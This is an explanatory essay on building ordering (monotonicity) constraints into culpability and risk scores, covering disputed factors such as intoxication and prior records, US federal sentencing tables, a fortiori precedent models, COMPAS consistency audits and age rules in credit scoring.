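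More seriously, a refinement can leave the rule with no practical effect. Brown proves that if we can divide a situation into parts however we like, requiring the values of the parts to add up places almost no limit on the values of whole situations. Even the view inspired by Kant can be made additive if combinations such as "virtuous only if unhappy" may count as parts. An engineer could do the same by adding an input for "reckless and harm 3". A negative weight on that input could bring back the original drop from 0.66 to 0.58. The harm ordering would still hold formally, because no real reckless case can move from harm 2 to harm 3 without changing the extra input, but it would no longer prevent the drop.

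A person should be able to apply a refinement without first deciding how much blame is due, as they can with "harm without consent". If the refinement were "harm of the kind that makes someone more culpable", the rule would be true by definition and no audit could find a violation. A refinement should also apply to a whole class of cases, not just the case that prompted it.

Particularists might still think the exercise misguided, but theirs is a poor objection to using a principle in a classifier. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*, describes their view that principles are "at best crutches" which a morally sensitive person would not need. A model that has learned about grave reckless harm from nine verdicts has no such sensitivity.

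### Features whose direction is in dispute

Harm is one of the easier cases. For mental disorder, a designer would have trouble deciding even whether it should raise or lower culpability. In an experiment described in *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, students were more likely to find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity if the defendant had psychosis rather than psychopathy, and brain images showing damage also made that verdict more likely. In a similar experiment on the death penalty, neuroscientific evidence made a death sentence less likely, but only for defendants at high risk of being dangerous in future.

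By contrast, *Neither mad nor bad?* reports that calling a defendant "psychopathic" increased support for a death sentence, compared with saying the same defendant had no mental disorder. A single yes-or-no input for mental disorder would therefore combine conditions that people treat as excuses with at least one that they treat as aggravating.

Separating the diagnoses would help, but the direction of the effect can change even within one diagnosis. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* examined how lay people respond to brain evidence of an impulse-control disorder. The evidence led them to choose shorter prison terms and longer terms of involuntary hospitalisation, though neither effect was large. Both effects make sense if the disorder lowers blame and raises concern about what the person will do next, so the direction depends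 on which decision the score is for.

Youth also lowers blame and raises predicted risk. Blame itself rises with age over only part of the range. A 25-year-old may deserve more blame than a 13-year-old for the same act, but hardly anyone thinks a 60-year-old deserves more than a 40-year-old. The weak constraint allows a curve that rises and then levels off, but a strict one does not.

Whether intoxication should raise or lower a culpability score depends on how the person became intoxicated. It excuses someone whose drink was spiked, but not someone who took a drug to work up the courage to kill, and the planning arguably makes things worse. Lawyers use the phrase *actio libera in causa* for cases in which people create the conditions of their own defence. The direction for duress, which seemed obvious in the culpability example, can also depend on how the duress arose. A man who arranges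 for a friend to threaten him so that he will have an excuse should not get a lower score because of the threat.

People disagree about whether a prior record makes an offender more culpable. One view is that repeat offenders are more culpable because they ignored a clear warning. Another is that they have already served their sentences for the earlier crimes, so counting those crimes again punishes them twice. A long record might suggest less blame if it reflects an addiction that left the person with little control. Developers have to settle this disagreement to use the record in a culpability model, but not to use it in a model that predicts reoffending.

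### Which exceptions a constraint can express

Some apparent exceptions come from a missing input. Suppose a judge is more lenient with a negligent driver whose own child dies in the crash than with one whose child breaks an arm. The judge may be responding to the driver's grief rather than to the greater harm. If the model had a separate input for the offender's suffering, the score could fall as suffering rises and still never fall as harm rises. An ordinary monotonicity constraint on harm is enough here, because harm moves the score in the same direction at every level of suffering.

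Intoxication needs a conditional constraint, because its direction really does change with the context. Let t be 1 if the person was intoxicated and 0 if not, and let x stand for the other inputs:

f(x, t = 1) ≥ f(x, t = 0) if the person got intoxicated in order to commit the crime

f(x, t = 1) ≤ f(x, t = 0) if someone else drugged the person without their knowledge

A look-up table can impose these inequalities directly, row by row. Any other monotone design can impose them with two separate inputs, "drugged by someone else", which can only lower the score, and "intoxicated for the purpose", which can only raise it. Neither rule covers people who simply drank too much, and the designer can leave a third input for them unconstrained.

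A conditional constraint depends on getting the condition right. If a police report doesn't say who spiked the drink, or a language model misreads the report, the person loses an excuse and may be given an aggravating factor instead. An error about the condition changes the direction in which the score moves, whereas an error about the degree of harm changes only the size of the move. The condition also has to be something a form can record, so a rule that says "except where the context reverses it" is unusable.

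If the direction of a factor's effect depends on the decision, the designer needs two models, each with its own ordinary monotonicity constraint. For example, an impulse-control disorder can lower a culpability score and raise a score for the risk of future violence.

No conditional constraint can express a real moral disagreement, because no input records which side is right. People who think results matter and people who think they are mere luck can still both accept that more harm never lowers culpability, even if they disagree about how steep the curve should be. But if one side says that a prior record raises blame and the other says that it lowers it, only a flat curve, where the record has no effect, satisfies both. Leaving the input unconstrained doesn't avoid the choice either, since the model will then learn the direction favoured by whoever supplied the verdicts.

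## How do courts and lenders enforce orderings of this kind?

People disagree about whether a prior record makes an offender more culpable, but American federal courts can't wait for the argument to end. Their guidelines raise the recommended sentence as the record gets longer. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, puts this ordering into a table with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Each cell gives a range of months in prison. A few of the cells are:

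| Offence level | History I | History III | History VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| 21 | 37–46 | 46–57 | 77–96 |
| 22 | 41–51 | 51–63 | 84–105 |
| 26 | 63–78 | 78–97 | 120–150 |
| 34 | 151–188 | 188–235 | 262–327 |

Neither end of the range falls as the offence level or the history category rises, which anyone can confirm with 467 comparisons between neighbouring cells. The ordering allows ties. For example, the first eight levels all carry 0–6 months in history category I, and level 43 means life in every category.

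The rules for finding a defendant's cell in the sentencing table also contain orderings. Robbery starts at level 20. Possessing or brandishing a gun adds five levels, otherwise using it adds six, and firing it adds seven. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) redefined the six-level step as using the gun to convey a specific threat, for example by pointing it at a particular victim.

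The guidelines also specify trade-offs that monotonicity leaves open. Each past prison sentence of more than 13 months counts for three points, a shorter one of at least 60 days for two, and most others for one. Three one-point sentences therefore count as much as one long one. Chen and Ye's felony ordering did not specify this kind of trade-off. In the table, moving from History I to History III at level 20 raises the range exactly as much as adding two offence levels.

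### What judges may do with the range

Sentences need not follow the ordering built into the table. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory. For the next two decades, judges calculated the range, considered "departures" (exceptions described in the guidelines) and then weighed the broader factors that Congress lists in the sentencing statute. A sentence outside the range based on those statutory factors is called a variance. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that courts had come to rely increasingly on the statutory factors, which let them consider more about the defendant. The Commission therefore removed the departure step. Since 1 November 2025, courts have calculated the range and then applied the statutory factors, according to National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025).

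A judge who makes an exception must now give reasons instead of relying on a matching clause in the guidelines, and a higher court can review the sentence on appeal. A higher level can also get a shorter sentence without any exception. For example, one judge can give 41 months at level 20 while another gives 37 at level 21, both within the recommended ranges.

The ordering also holds only within one edition of the guidelines. In April 2026 the Commission adopted further amendments that would adjust the rules on economic crime for inflation for the first time in over ten years (Davis Vanguard, *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026). Offence levels for fraud rise with the dollars lost, so after such an adjustment someone who steals slightly more than an earlier offender can get a lower level. That seems right, since the same dollars are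 worth less, but an auditor who compared cases across editions would count it as a violation.

### Shorter sentences for those who know more

A defendant who helps convict others can get a much shorter sentence. If the prosecutor asks, the judge can even go below a statutory minimum. When the Commission deleted departures, it kept its provision on assistance in another form.

Suppose a drug ring's leader is at offense level 34 and a courier is at level 26, and neither has a criminal record. Their sentencing ranges start at 151 and 63 months. The leader testifies against suppliers, and the judge takes off 60%, leaving about 60 months. The courier is willing to testify too but knows nobody except the leader, and gets 63 months. If the courier's crime carries a ten-year minimum, a much smaller cut reverses their order, because anything over about a fifth puts the leader below the courier's 120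 months.

Judge Frank Easterbrook called this "inverted sentencing" in *United States v. Brigham*, a 1992 appeal in which a driver had received the ten-year minimum and the ringleader, who cooperated, had received less. The ordering still holds formally, because cooperation is a separate input and the leader would have received more if both defendants had cooperated equally. But having something to offer depends on a defendant's place in the ring, so a more serious role in the crime can lead to the discount, and a constraint that holds cooperation fixed doesn't account for that.

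Supporters of the discount say that prosecutors often can't convict the heads of criminal organisations without help from insiders, and that insiders facing long sentences won't talk unless they get something in return. Punishing one leader less than he deserves may therefore prevent a great deal of harm. Critics reply that the discount favours high-ranking offenders, tempts witnesses to say whatever the prosecutor needs, and leaves the decision largely to the prosecutor, who is a party to the case. A court can override a prosecutor's refusal to ask for the reduction only on narrow grounds, such as racial bias.

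Easterbrook accepted that rewards for information were necessary and objected mainly to the mandatory minimum, which in practice binds only people with no useful information to offer. The minimum seems the better thing to change. A rule that no cooperator may receive a shorter sentence than a less culpable defendant would restore the ordering, but in the example it would cap the leader's discount at 58%, and the leader might then stay silent. The prosecutor loses much less if the minimum is removed for the courier. In 1994 Congress did roughly this for some drug offenders with little or no criminal record, who can escape the minimum by telling the government everything they know, even if it is useless.

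### Precedents that bind stronger cases

Courts that follow precedent enforce an ordering without any table. If a court has granted bail to one person, it should also grant it to someone with an even better case. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, and the philosopher John Horty turned it into a formal "result model". Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrates the model with three factors. A risk of reoffending counts against bail, while a history of appearing for trial and strong ties to the community count for it. The model works like this:

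1. Record which factors each decided case had, and its outcome.
2. Compare a new case with a decided one. The new case is at least as strong for bail if it has every supporting factor that the old one had, and no opposing factor that the old one lacked.
3. If the old case ended in bail and the new one is at least as strong, the court must grant bail.
4. For refusals, apply the same rule with the sides exchanged.

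Let X be the factors supporting bail in the old case and Y the factors opposing it. If the court granted bail, that decision requires bail in any new case (X′, Y′) with X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y.

In van Woerkom's example, a judge has granted bail to someone with strong ties and no risk of reoffending, but no history of appearing. Add an invented second case, in which a judge refused bail to someone who had a history of appearing but posed a risk and had no ties. The two decisions settle four of the eight possible cases:

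| | Neither | Appears only | Ties only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | Open | Open | Granted | Must grant |
| Risk | Must refuse | Refused | Open | Open |

Nobody has yet had to say how much ties weigh against risk. The next judge to hear a case that precedent leaves open will decide it, and that decision will bind others. The court therefore builds its ordering one case at a time, whereas the Sentencing Commission had to fill in every cell of its table in advance.

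A judge who wants to treat a new case differently has to *distinguish* it by pointing to a relevant difference. If a defendant had both ties and a history of appearing but had just bought a forged passport, the judge could refuse bail, because the passport is an opposing factor that the earlier case lacked. The exception then becomes part of the record and constrains later judges.

The model also works for scores. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence and a risk score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four priors and a score of 8. If youth, priors and being male all raise the score, a 25-year-old woman with two priors must score between 5 and 8.

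### When past decisions conflict

Suppose a judge now refuses bail to someone with no risk, a history of appearing and strong ties. This is the strongest possible case for bail, so under the result model the refusal requires the court to refuse everybody. The first precedent still requires bail for anyone with strong ties and no risk, so the precedents now require both outcomes in two of the eight cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a similar deadlock and adds the dates of cases and the hierarchy of courts to the model, so that conflicts can be resolved, for example by preferring the higher court's decision.

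*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops another solution that Horty had suggested. It uses Horty's "reason model", in which each decision also records the court's reason, and that reason outranks every opposing consideration present in the case. A later court may not introduce any new contradiction, but it doesn't have to repair old ones.

Take two conflicting bail decisions, with a serious charge as a second factor against bail:

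- A defendant with ties, a history of appearing and a risk of reoffending got bail because of the ties.
- A defendant with ties, a risk and a serious charge did not get bail, because of the risk.

The first decision ranks ties above risk, and the second ranks risk above ties. A third defendant has all four factors: ties, a history of appearing, risk and the charge. The court can't refuse bail because of the risk alone, since that would rank risk above ties and a history of appearing combined, a new contradiction of the first decision. But it can refuse bail because of the risk and the charge together, or grant it because of the ties and the history together.

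Canavotto proves that some decision is always permitted, however badly the precedents conflict. Checking a proposed decision against 1,000 precedents on each side takes at most 3,000 comparisons of reasons. With only 20 factors, checking every possible pair of opposing reasons would take more than a million. The drawback of tolerating conflicts is that old contradictions remain, and courts can go on citing either side.

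### How well do real records follow the ordering?

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, treated the rows of several data sets as decided cases. They used the data to determine which outcome higher values of each feature favour. They then counted a row as consistent if no row with the opposite outcome would have forced a different result.

| Records | What set the outcome | Cases | Consistent |
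|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Whether they reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, age and priors only | Whether they reoffended | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| COMPAS, age and priors only | A fixed risk rule | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | A formula for the legal rule | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | Eligibility rules | 99,988 | 48.5% |

The 8.1% comes from a measure that is extremely sensitive to exceptions, as the bail example suggests, so it does not mean that prior offences fail to predict reoffending. One 49-year-old woman with no prior offences reoffended, and by the ordering, 2,296 of the 2,859 people who did not reoffend should have done so too. A 23-year-old man with 11 priors did not reoffend, which made another 1,765 cases inconsistent. Courts can be required to treat like cases alike, but as van Woerkom and colleagues point out, nobody who commits a crime sets a precedent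 that others will follow. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule based on age and priors, every case was consistent.

The two sets of legal rules fell short for a different reason. In the welfare example, a pensioner can claim for visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance has no single direction. After Van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex (which only determined the pension age) and adjusted the rules to match, consistency rose to 100%. The tort rule has a similar reversal. Breaking a statute can make an act unlawful, but under the formula it also defeats the claim if the statute fails a further condition. Both are conditional orderings, like the one intoxication required, and they come from ordinary legal drafting.

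When van Woerkom and colleagues compared the COMPAS program's raw risk scores with five facts about each defendant, including age and number of priors, consistency was 0%. The scores should be more consistent than the reoffending records, because they are a weighted sum, which always respects the directions of its inputs. The researchers attribute the result to missing inputs. The program also uses information that the public data lack, such as drug problems, so two defendants who look comparable may not be. An audit of a finished model can therefore report violations where there are none if the auditor lacks some of the model's inputs.

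For the level of supervision that COMPAS recommends, the main inputs are known, namely its three risk scores. Here 84% of cases were consistent using raw scores (81% in van Woerkom's later analysis) and 100% after the program had converted each score to a scale from 1 to 10. That shouldn't be possible, because merging scores into coarser groups can create conflicts but can't remove them. The researchers traced the anomaly to pairs like these two men:

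| | Raw reoffending score | Converted score | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.14 | 7 | 3 |
| Second man | 0.11 | 8 | 4 |

The second man also had lower raw scores for violence and for missing court, but COMPAS recommended closer supervision for him. The 2024 paper treated the conversion as an error in the data. By 2025 van Woerkom had a better explanation, that the program ranks people against different comparison groups. The records fit three such groups for the reoffending score, two of them almost entirely male. So the raw scores and the recommendations may each be ordered consistently, while the conversion between them reverses the order of some people. Testing for an ordering exposed this problem in records that researchers had studied for years, often using only the converted scores.

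### Age in credit scoring

American credit law contains an ordering that lenders must obey in every decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to consider age, but makes an exception for scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound". The current text, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lets such a system use age to predict repayment as long as it does not give an elderly applicant's age (62 or older) a negative value. If the system awards points by age group, the elderly must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group.

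Suppose a lender's data support 12 points for people under 30, 20 for those aged 30 to 44, 27 for those aged 45 to 61 and 22 for everyone older. The lender must give the oldest group at least as many points as any other group, either by raising the 22 or by lowering the 27. This requirement is weaker than making the score rise with age, since people of 50 could still get fewer points than people of 40. A model that is monotone in age would comply, but it would also constrain comparisons that the regulation does not restrict.

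Many lenders avoid the problem by leaving age out of their scoring systems. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* explains that credit bureau scores do not consider age. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* adds that a system without age doesn't have to meet the statistical soundness test.

Other lenders have used separate scorecards for different ages, commonly one for people up to 25 and one for everybody older. BankersOnline describes the problem of a 63-year-old who fails on the older group's card but would have passed on the younger one. This violates monotonicity as defined for the culpability model, but it isn't necessarily unlawful under the CFPB's commentary. If a card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly, the system does not count as scoring age. If the elderly have a narrower card, the lender must make sure that it doesn't disadvantage them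 "as a class", whereas monotonicity would protect each person.

The exceptions depend on whether a loan officer or a scoring system makes the decision. Either may favour applicants aged 62 or over. A loan officer may also count age against an applicant, but only as it bears on the facts of the case. The CFPB gives the example of an elderly applicant who wants a 30-year mortgage with 5% down. The borrower may die before the loan is repaid, and selling the house could cost more than the borrower's stake in it, so the officer may ask for a larger deposit or a shorter term. A scoring system may not take points off because an applicant is elderly.

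Regulation B also bars lenders from automatically discounting income because it comes from a pension or part-time work, a practice that would let a model penalise retired people without using their age. But in April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful because of its results. The change took effect on 21 July, and neutral criteria now break the rule only if the lender intends them as proxies. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the Bureau has abandoned 50 years of consistent authority, while Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the statute. The rule about points for age, an ordering that lenders can build into their models, remains in place for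 now.

### Why lenders make other inputs monotone

Credit models often require risk to rise with late payments, and the age rule does not explain why. In an earlier paper on credit scoring, Chen and Ye write that regulators would hardly accept a model without such orderings, but they cite no rule that requires them. The section of Regulation B on evaluating applicants has no such requirement for late payments.

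Lenders enforce these orderings partly because they have to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. If more late payments could improve a score, "too many late payments" might be a false explanation. In a monotone model, that explanation can't get the direction of the effect wrong, because fewer late payments would never have made the score worse.

Credit records can also be misleading. Chen and Ye observe that lenders often sell badly overdue accounts to collection agencies, which pursue payment aggressively, so the worst delays may appear less risky than they are. People with a default on their record also struggle to get new credit, so few of them appear in the data. As with the asthma patients, past treatment has changed the outcomes, so the lender has good reason to trust the ordering over the records.

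Late payments can be misleading, for example when a thief ran up the debts. Regulation B requires a lender that considers credit history to also consider, if the applicant asks, any information suggesting that the history does not reflect the applicant's creditworthiness. Because this happens outside the score, the model can keep its ordering without exceptions, but only applicants who know to ask will benefit.
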